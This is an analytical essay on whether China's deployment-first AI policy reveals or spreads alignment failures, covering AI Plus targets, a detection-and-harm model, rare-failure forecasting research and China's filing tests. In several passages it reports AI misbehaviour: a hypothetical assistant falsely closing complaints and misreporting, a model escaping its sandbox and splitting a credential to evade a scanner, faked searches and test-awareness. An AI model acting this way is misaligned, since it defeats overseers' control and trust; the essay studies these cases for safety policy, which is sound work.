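# Does a deployment-first national AI strategy reveal alignment failures earlier or spread them wider?

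## What is a deployment-first AI strategy?

A deployment-first AI strategy is a national policy that puts wide use of existing AI ahead of building the most capable models. China is the main example. Since August 2025, its central government has pressed factories, hospitals, schools and city halls to adopt AI, with numerical targets for 2027 and 2030. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known instead for building the strongest models in the world. Their approach is frontier-focused, meaning that they put building the most capable models first and often test or restrict them before wide release.

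The difference bears on a central problem of AI safety, which is that AI systems sometimes pursue things that neither their developers nor their users intended. They may flatter, deceive or go beyond their instructions. Broad use of fairly modest systems could reveal such behaviour while little is at stake, or it could spread the same fault to thousands of workplaces where nobody is watching for it.

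A deployment-first strategy could plausibly reveal alignment failures earlier or spread them wider. A laboratory can test only for what its staff think of, while millions of users bring requests that nobody planned for, and a weak system's mistakes will usually do less harm than a strong one's. In this sense, early deployment works like a very large trial. But a trial needs someone to notice a fault and report it to somebody who can fix it. People flattered by a chatbot tend to be pleased, so they may not report the flattery as a fault. And once a hospital or ministry has built its routines around a model, fixing a fault becomes slow and expensive. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on what a government asks people to deploy and what it asks them to watch for.

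### The AI Plus targets

The central text is the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 26 August 2025. "Opinions" of this kind are instructions to ministries and local governments. These cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Applications include crop breeding, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, emotional companionship, government paperwork and the handling of bids for public contracts. Little of this was new in 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces the slogan back to 2016, through years of local trials with "AI+" transport, health and security.

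The two targets that drew most of the attention are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A smart terminal is a device with AI built in. China Electronics News (2025), a trade paper, gives internet-connected cars, AI phones and smart-home equipment as examples. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is looser than the English translation because its percentages apply to "applications such as" terminals and agents, an open-ended list.

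The State Council did not say what the 70 per cent is a share of. It could be people, households, firms or devices sold. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, asked a number of people, some of them Chinese specialists in law and policy. He reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that they disagreed on whether the rates cover the six fields or the whole economy, and that most said the text does not settle it. He thinks nobody could measure the rates even if the wording were clear, and calls such targets "more gestural than actual". The United States Studies Centre also found no guidance on measurement. In 2026 Chinese ministries introduced national standards that define and grade AI terminals, according to China Electronics News. The standards help to settle which phones count as AI phones, but calculating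 a rate still requires a denominator.

Commentators have described the targets in different ways, none of which matches what the State Council wrote. The South China Morning Post's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) described the 2030 figure as a target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of China's economy. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described applications spreading across "90 percent of wide swaths of its economy". The newsletter Geopolitechs took the 2027 figure to mean 70% of people in China, while *China's AI blueprint* (2025), an editorial in the state magazine Beijing Review, took it to mean the penetration rate of "AI technology" in general. A country could pass 90% on smart devices simply because people replace their phones, while most of its economic output was still produced without AI.

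Actual use by firms is a separate and much lower figure. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a release from the state newspaper Global Times, puts AI adoption among China's larger manufacturers at just over 30%. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a Zhejiang University professor who called current efforts to combine AI with other fields superficial, and Sheehan doubts that indebted local governments can pay for much more. A pilot project that sits idle produces neither harm nor feedback about faults.

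### What the documents ask people to watch for

The fourteenth paragraph of the opinions covers safety. In it, the State Council lists risks from opaque models, hallucinations (confident statements that a model has made up) and algorithmic bias. The council asks for better assessment and monitoring of AI, with risk warnings and an emergency response system. These concerns are at least partly relevant to alignment. But the paragraph has no numbers or deadlines, unlike the adoption targets, and it does not assign a named body to collect reports of faults.

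That imbalance may shape what officials do. Sheehan describes such documents as a "call-and-response" in which Beijing signals a priority and local officials expect promotion for doing almost anything to advance it. An official may therefore gain more from launching a chatbot for residents than from reporting that it misleads them. But the State Council also asks for better management systems for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance", and Sheehan reads the policy partly as political cover for experiments that fail. Officials who fear punishment less might admit faults more readily. The policy text could support either expectation, so testing them would require evidence of how officials behave.

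The 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's overall programme for 2026 to 2030, raised the initiative's status. The legislature passed the plan on 12 March 2026 and the government published it a day later, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a separate box on AI Plus that repeats the six fields and includes a promise to use large language models in government "in a safe, prudent, and orderly manner". The plan's table of twenty major indicators does not include the 70% and 90% figures. Its closest entry is the digital economy's share of national output.

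One passage in the plan comes close to the hopeful view of deployment. It calls for "high-value application scenarios" to drive both the deployment of models and their "iterative upgrading". This implies that use will improve the product, but the passage does not specify whether the improvement concerns accuracy, sales or safety.

The planners promise to manage risk over the whole life of an AI system and to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment. Public AI services with influence on opinion already have to pass a check before launch, known as filing. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), reviews every mention of AI in the plan and judges the amount of safety content notable for a general economic plan. It also finds that the only concrete risks named are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. These are mainly things that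 people and companies do with AI, and the list does not include deception by the system itself.

The plan also uses the phrase "trigger-based regulation" for new industries. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, that regulators let a technology spread and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. In practice, this often means waiting until problems have become highly visible and politically awkward. Zhang sees a similarly tolerant stance towards generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Such a system can react quickly to a scandal, but it is much less able to address a fault that users never recognise, because nothing prompts regulators to act.

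### Is China really application-first?

Sheehan thinks China does put deployment first. He says the opinions give "relatively little attention to frontier AI development in general" and never cite artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities, as what will drive change. He says he cannot rule out that the talk of applications hides a secret AGI programme. His main argument against this is that China has limited money, chips and official attention, and the largest public effort to mobilise them is directed at applications. MERICS, a German research institute on China, also contrasts China's efforts to spread AI through its economy with the billions that the United States is spending on superintelligence.

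Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation rejects the deployment-first label for China's strategy. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that the strategy rests on "two inseparable pillars", frontier breakthroughs and broad deployment, that strengthen each other. As evidence, he cites the 2017 national AI plan, which included theory for general AI models, a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI, and the founding of the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Several cities and provinces have since adopted AGI programmes. He argues that deployment brings the Party money and legitimacy, while frontier research gives it control over the technology.

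The history is solid and shows that Chinese leaders are not indifferent to the frontier. Johnson's interpretation of the AI Plus opinions is weaker. He takes their emphasis on terminals and agents to mean that the State Council had in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. That reads too much into the emphasis if the terminals include AI phones and smart-home equipment.

The five-year plan, published after both men wrote, offers some support for each man's view. Its drafters call for "exploring pathways towards general AI", which aisafetychina counts as the first appearance of AGI in a major national document since a brief mention at a leadership meeting in 2023. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a less ambitious goal. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the phrase appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026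 work report, which suggests that the goal is distant and not urgent. Money is still going into hardware, including a computing cluster with 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors that is now in service.

"Deployment-first" is therefore a fair description if it means an order of priorities. The plan's targets and deadlines are for application, but it also includes frontier research, which has funding, and some Chinese firms have gone well beyond what a policy of modest systems would require. Singer and Sheehan (2025) wrote in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the DeepSeek-R1 model of early 2025 placed Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted fifteen Chinese organisations and four American ones that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on the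 sharing platform Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it omits American developers that don't release their largest models this way. It still shows that strong models are available to Chinese hospitals and city governments.

The United States has no close equivalent of China's AI Plus targets, and its focus on frontier AI comes mostly from companies. Jernite and colleagues describe a path set by a few dominant firms, with the federal government supporting them. Where Washington does have a policy, it resembles China's. Writing for DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, compared China's five-year plan with the US AI Action Plan. He found that both governments want to speed up AI development and diffusion, and that both favour open-source models despite the safety risks.

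American developers also release their systems to mass audiences, as with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and they learn from failures in daily use as well as from tests. China differs in that the state pushes AI into public services and ordinary firms, many of which have no staff able to judge a model's behaviour. The difference between the two countries is one of emphasis, and a fault found in a Chinese city office might equally have been found in an American one.

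Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports an estimate by the state-run China Internet Network Information Center that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. The most common use was asking questions, which 76% of users did, so mass use so far mostly means conversation with a chatbot. The State Council wants agents everywhere by 2030. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers have no effect until a person acts on them, an agent can act by itself.

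### Four kinds of failure

People use "AI failure" for very different events, and the conclusion about early deployment depends on which kind they mean. Imagine a Chinese city that gives its residents an AI assistant to answer questions and process complaints.

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. For example, the city tells the assistant to reduce the backlog of complaints. The assistant marks several hundred as resolved although nobody has dealt with them, then reports a successful week. The software still works, but it has taken a shortcut to lower the count and left that out of its report.

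Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, with the system working as that person intends. For example, a fraudster uses an audio generator to clone a city official's voice, then phones pensioners and persuades them to transfer their savings.

A plain error is a wrong result that doesn't come from an unintended aim. For example, a resident asks when the pension office closes, and the assistant gives another district's hours because its records are out of date.

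A breach of content rules is output that the law forbids, whether or not it is true or useful. For example, an accurate, balanced answer about a banned political subject can satisfy the user and still get the provider in trouble with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and public AI services.

Error, deception and intended behavior can be hard to tell apart. A made-up legal citation is an error if the model merely garbled its training data, but it begins to look like deception if the model also claims to have checked the citation in a database it never opened. An evasive answer about politics may frustrate the user but still be what the developer intended.

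Wide use exposes the four kinds of failure unevenly. The resident who finds the pension office shut knows at once that the assistant was wrong. The pensioner who loses money will probably go to the police. A state apparatus looks for forbidden political content. The closed complaints could go unnoticed for months, since the people who read the weekly report like what they see.

Official Chinese statistics do not separate these categories, and the history of the regulator, the CAC, helps explain why. According to Singer and Sheehan, the CAC began by managing internet content and later expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms. Its early AI rules grew out of worry about information, specifically about recommendation algorithms that might crowd out official news and about "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual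 scenes. The categories also blur because one Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, according to a translator's note to the AI Plus opinions.

Enforcement figures therefore count what inspectors can act on, which is mostly posts, accounts and apps. A forged video, a false medical claim and a forbidden opinion can each count as one item removed. The assistant that quietly closed the complaints would probably not be counted, because it has published nothing unlawful.

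## When does wider use reveal faults sooner, and at what cost?

Suppose hundreds of Chinese cities, instead of one, use the assistant that quietly closes complaints. Somebody would probably catch the fault sooner, because more residents would ask what had happened to their complaints. But the assistant would also keep closing complaints in all of those cities until someone fixed it.

### A simple model of detection and harm

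The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and real faults behave less regularly.

Let N be the number of uses per day and p the chance that any one use sets off the fault. The fault then occurs N × p times a day on average. Most of these occurrences pass without comment. Let r be the reporting rate, meaning the share of occurrences that someone recognises and reports to a party able to fix the fault. The expected wait for the first useful report is

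1 / (N × p × r) days.

On average, the fault occurs 1/r times up to and including the occurrence that somebody reports. It then keeps occurring during the repair lag, T, which is the number of days between that report and the fault's removal from use. The expected total is therefore

1/r + N × p × T.

Wider use (a larger N) shortens the time before a fault is discovered but increases the harm done while it is being repaired. It doesn't change the harm done before discovery, because the fault still occurs 1/r times, but over a shorter period.

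The fault in the table occurs once in a million uses. The first two rows have the same reporting rate and a 30-day repair lag, and the later rows change one or both.

| Release | Uses per day | Reporting rate | Repair lag | Wait for first report | Total occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 10 days | 4,000 |
| Small | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 1,000 days | 1,030 |
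| Small, closely monitored | 1 million | 1 in 10 | 30 days | 10 days | 40 |
| Wide, closely monitored | 100 million | 1 in 10 | 30 days | 2.4 hours | 3,010 |
| Wide, quickly repaired | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days | 10 days | 1,300 |

The wide release exposes the fault in 10 days, while the small one takes almost three years, but the wide release also produces about four times as many occurrences. With close monitoring, the small release exposes the fault in 10 days too, with a hundredth of the wide release's harm. So a government that wants to find faults early can add users or add people to monitor the system. Adding monitoring does much less damage, though it costs money because somebody has to read the conversations or check what the system did.

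At 100 million uses a day, three-quarters of the harm occurs after the first report, so better monitoring helps less and faster repair helps more. With these values of p, r and T, the harm during repair exceeds the harm before discovery once use passes about 33 million a day.

A small release that nobody monitors can also make a faulty system look safe. In a 90-day pilot with a million uses a day, the fault would occur about 90 times, and there would be a 91% chance that nobody reported it. An official who took the lack of reports as evidence of safety would then expand the system without fixing the fault. If monitoring raised the reporting rate to one in 10, the chance of receiving no reports would fall to about one in 8,000.

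The same arithmetic applies to American chatbots, but a company that runs its own chatbot can at least examine conversations in one place. When a hospital runs a model on its own computers, the model's developer may never see those conversations.

### What a clean test can rule out

Developers would prefer to find faults before release, but tests without failures don't rule faults out. If a fault's true rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. It credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for samples of more than 30.

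A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests cannot rule out a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that fault would occur 100,000 times daily. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault takes three million tests without a failure. The same limit applies to the samples of test questions that Chinese companies use before launch.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore advises readers who find a "zero events" result to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grader catches only half of an AI system's failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

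Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made this kind of allowance in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They audited a sample of about 700,000 items from ChatGPT's real use of GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misaligned behaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the frequency of any new type near 0.0004%. They claimed only that no new type was more common than about 0.003%, because they assumed their audit might miss any type that occurred fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. A fault just under that threshold could still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million uses.

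Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecasting rare failures from a small sample. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that looks safe after one answer may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises fairly regularly as the set grows. They convert each probability, q, to a score of −log(−log q), and the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

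Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also used multiple-choice questions, with up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, to test whether an AI assistant would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest chance of making such a choice were off by five percentage points on average.

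These are good results for such small samples, but the researchers had to name the behaviour before they could forecast it. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, far short of the billions of daily queries they have in mind.

Rare answers also take many samples to find by brute force. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer. The researchers push a copy of a model towards harmful answers, then correct the count by how likely the original was to give each answer. One model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sampled one answer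 to each. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of them. These results mostly concern misuse, though the researchers also applied the method to flattery and made-up facts.

Past use can make later tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from a new model, and counted the faults in the new replies to forecast how often they would occur after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Among faults whose rate changed by half or more, they predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it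 had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

So mass use gives developers real conversations on which to test the next system before anyone depends on it, a benefit that the simple model leaves out. A developer needs consent, records and competent graders to use these conversations, but it may not need a mass audience of its own. When Williams and colleagues used public chat logs from 2023 and 2024, their average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. A country with fewer users could therefore learn a fair amount from published conversations.

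### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the best-known argument for learning through release. Its approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", is to release successive systems and use what happens to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement OpenAI published in March 2025, bases the argument on how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, which would justify treating current systems with caution out of proportion to their apparent power. It at first withheld its GPT-2 model for that reason. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each resembles the last, experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

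There is evidence that laboratory tests miss some faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a study of models given extra training to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. A ministry choosing a friendly assistant by its test scores would not have seen the problem.

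OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer case, in which staff had limited use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to GitHub. The existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions. It then restored limited access.

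OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It did so for a release with few users and close monitoring, as in the third row of the table, but it gives little support for putting a comparable model into thousands of offices and waiting for complaints. OpenAI could pause the model because no hospital or tax office depended on it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the 2025 statement (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the statement tilts OpenAI towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That evidence often comes from the harm itself, so a developer that keeps releasing until it has proof of danger must accept roughly 1/r occurrences of each fault before hearing of it. OpenAI does allow that some future models may be too risky for wide release. It suggests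 restricting these to trusted users or controlled settings, or releasing only tools that the AI has developed.

### Faults that more users will not reveal

The formula uses fixed values for p and r, but for several important kinds of fault these values vary, or one of them is close to zero.

Some faults appear only in more capable systems. According to OpenAI, its earlier models gave up on the GitHub step when the sandbox blocked them. For those models p was effectively zero, so a billion more uses would not have revealed the escape. How much early use can teach therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI is right that progress is continuous. If strong systems have the same faults as weak ones in exaggerated form, years of experience with a modest chatbot are useful preparation. Flattery and invented facts may well fit that pattern. Breaking out of a sandbox fits it less well, because a model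 can't do it at all until it reaches a certain level of skill. This is less of a problem for China than it might seem, since some Chinese offices can run models close to the frontier.

Other faults are harder to find because the model conceals them. In another of OpenAI's incidents, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model described this openly in its comments, and a person reading them could have caught it. If a system also concealed its reasons, r would approach zero and the expected harm before discovery would grow without limit.

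Concealment also weakens laboratory tests, which gives real use an advantage. Williams and colleagues gave an AI detector records of a model's behaviour and asked it whether each came from a test. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can make the same distinction could behave well in the laboratory and badly in real use. The fault would then occur in ordinary use, where somebody would still have to notice it.

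Slow harms are hard to detect for a different reason. A person who gradually comes to rely on a flattering companion has no single bad conversation to report. Bengio and colleagues write that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. Complaint counts reveal little about such a problem because they depend on p multiplied by r. A common fault that few people recognise can produce as many reports as a rare one that everybody recognises. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that their guidance advises against using voluntary reports from doctors and patients to estimate how common a side effect is. A better method is to compare users with similar people who do not use the product, but such people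 are hard to find if 90% of the population uses it.

Finally, even with perfect reporting, a fault has to occur once before anyone can report it, and some failures are too severe to allow even once. One occurrence is tolerable for a wrongly closed complaint but would not be for an agent that shut down a regional power grid, and the formula would count the two as equal. For failures of that size, a government has to rely on testing and restrictions before release, even though a system can pass its tests and still have faults.

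### Evidence arrives while systems spread

The formula also treats the repair lag as constant. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to doubt this, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in his words as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form around it.

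Suppose the hospitals in the example have reorganised their work around the faulty system, so repair takes 300 days instead of 30. The wide release then produces 31,000 occurrences of the fault instead of 4,000. The closely monitored small release would produce 310 with the same repair time, but such a long repair is less likely because fewer people would have reorganised their work.

Collingridge's answer was to favour technologies that remain easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that this is expensive. He lists the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time that correction takes. These correspond closely to the quantities in the formula. A city that wants to be able to switch off its complaints assistant must keep enough trained staff to handle complaints without it, so it loses part of the saving that made the assistant attractive.

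Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Collingridge was mainly concerned with how hard a technology is to change once it is in use, but the evidence dilemma would exist even if change were easy, because the evidence may describe last year's systems. Bengio and colleagues also say that a few models now support applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them, and that repairs after release disrupt the services that use them.

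A deployment-first policy can ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence sooner, but it risks making the Collingridge dilemma worse. Which effect is larger depends on whether people discover a fault before they come to rely on the system. They would notice the wrong hours for the pension office well before then, but they might not notice flattery until after they rely on the system.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment applies similar reasoning to China's whole programme in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. He argues that the faster China spreads AI, the sooner a range of risks could appear. He thinks the plan's success might cause disruption faster than the state can manage. His main examples are unemployment among graduates and emotional dependence on AI companions. He also mentions more speculative risks, such as terrorists misusing open-weight models, which experts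 convened by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, are already discussing. Most of these risks are social effects or misuse, and his argument extends to alignment failures only if somebody can recognise them.

Singer also sees an opportunity for other governments to treat China as a "live, evolving experiment" in rapid adoption, learning from the results while China bears much of the harm. This is plausible for effects that show up in public, such as a fall in graduate hiring. It is less plausible for a fault in one hospital's software, which other governments will hear about only if the hospital reports it and someone publishes the report. The reporting rate is therefore lower for them than for the Chinese developer.

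One of Singer's examples suggests that the repair lag in China can be very short. During the four-day university entrance exam in 2025, Chinese technology companies had to turn off AI functions across the country to prevent cheating. The authorities knew in advance which functions they wanted off, and the companies ran those services themselves. Neither would be true of an unrecognised fault in an open-weight model that a hospital had already downloaded.

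## What does China check before a public AI service opens?

China's main check on a new public chatbot is a set of test questions. The company behind the chatbot can write the questions and mark the answers itself, and the CAC then decides whether to approve the service. This check grew out of an older, lighter procedure for recommendation algorithms. Both remain in force, so a chatbot may have to appear on two official lists.

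### The algorithm registry

The older list is the algorithm registry, the CAC's public database of algorithms that companies must file. It dates from rules that took effect on 1 March 2022, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The rules cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, systems that assign jobs to workers, and algorithms that generate content.

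Only services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" have to file. These phrases roughly describe services that could shape what many people think or help them to organise, such as a news feed but not a program that schedules factory machines. The 2022 rules don't define either phrase, and both recur in the later rules on deep synthesis and generative AI.

A company has ten working days after launching a service to file with the registry, so the registry is not really a check before launch. The company submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a report assessing its own algorithm, and a text for publication. Officials then have 30 working days to respond, and they must grant the filing if the documents are complete. A company that files false documents can lose its filing and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan,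 or about $14,000. Officials may also assess an algorithm themselves and order changes, but the filing doesn't depend on that assessment.

Rules on deep synthesis extended the registry in January 2023. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), companies that offer such services and those that supply the technology behind them must now both file if the service can influence opinion. A popular voice-cloning app and the firm that built its voice model might both have to file. Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for an algorithm filing: a signed commitment, a description of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment and the text for publication.

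The public sees very little of this. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the first thirty entries, which the CAC released in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a formula an outsider could have guessed, which adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

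The registry's user manual showed that companies give the government more information than the public sees. They must name each data set used in training, with its source, and declare any use of biometric or other personal information. They also upload the self-assessment, which stays private, so Sheehan and Du could not tell whether it was cursory or thorough. Companies do not appear to hand over their code. Officials may not have understood it, since staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

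These papers will include a fault only if the company has noticed it and chosen to write it down.

### Filing and registration

Generative AI has a stricter procedure. Its legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translated in AGORA), which seven agencies led by the CAC put into force on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider whose service can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules. Read literally, that would let the company file after launch. In practice, officials run a separate procedure, which the Guangzhou guide describes as filing for "going online".

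The company first assesses its model and writes a report. It submits its papers to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes them to the national office. If the national CAC approves the service, it issues a number and adds the service to a public list. Under the Interim Measures, officials can also inspect a provider and make it explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

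The Measures do not specify what tests, if any, officials must run themselves before approving a service. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that debate over the rules has focused more on their wording than on how officials apply them. In Beijing, officials offer companies one-to-one guidance through the process. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that 216 models in the city had completed filing by the end of February 2026. The two-month average does not show whether the officials' guidance helps companies repair their models or mainly helps them write acceptable reports.

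Local CAC offices handle registration, a lighter procedure for an application that directly calls a model somebody else has already filed. Once the application is online, its provider must display the name of the model and its filing number, or the application's own number.

Suppose a software firm builds the city's complaints assistant on a large developer's filed model. The firm would register the assistant, and the developer would already have tested the model's answers. But the fault came from an instruction to reduce the backlog combined with the power to mark complaints as resolved, and the firm added both after the developer's test. This kind of fault is therefore most likely to arise in the application, which gets a lighter check than the model.

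The list of applications is also growing faster than the list of services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. More than half of the filings and three-quarters of the registrations were made that year. The table follows both lists through 2026. Its figures come from two notices summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and from the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

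| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2025 | – | – | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

In ten months, the number of filed services rose by two-thirds and the number of registered applications more than doubled. The notices report only successes, not how many companies failed or withdrew, so nobody outside the CAC can calculate a pass rate or find out which faults caused a rejection.

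### The test

The standards committee TC260 published the test in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated both under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024 and 2026). The main numbers are the same in both. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, so some of the companies that take the test also helped write it.

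Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health | 50 | 450 |
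| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or unhelpfulness in medicine, counselling or finance | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The company decides how to divide the remaining 870 or more among the risks and must update the bank at least once a month.

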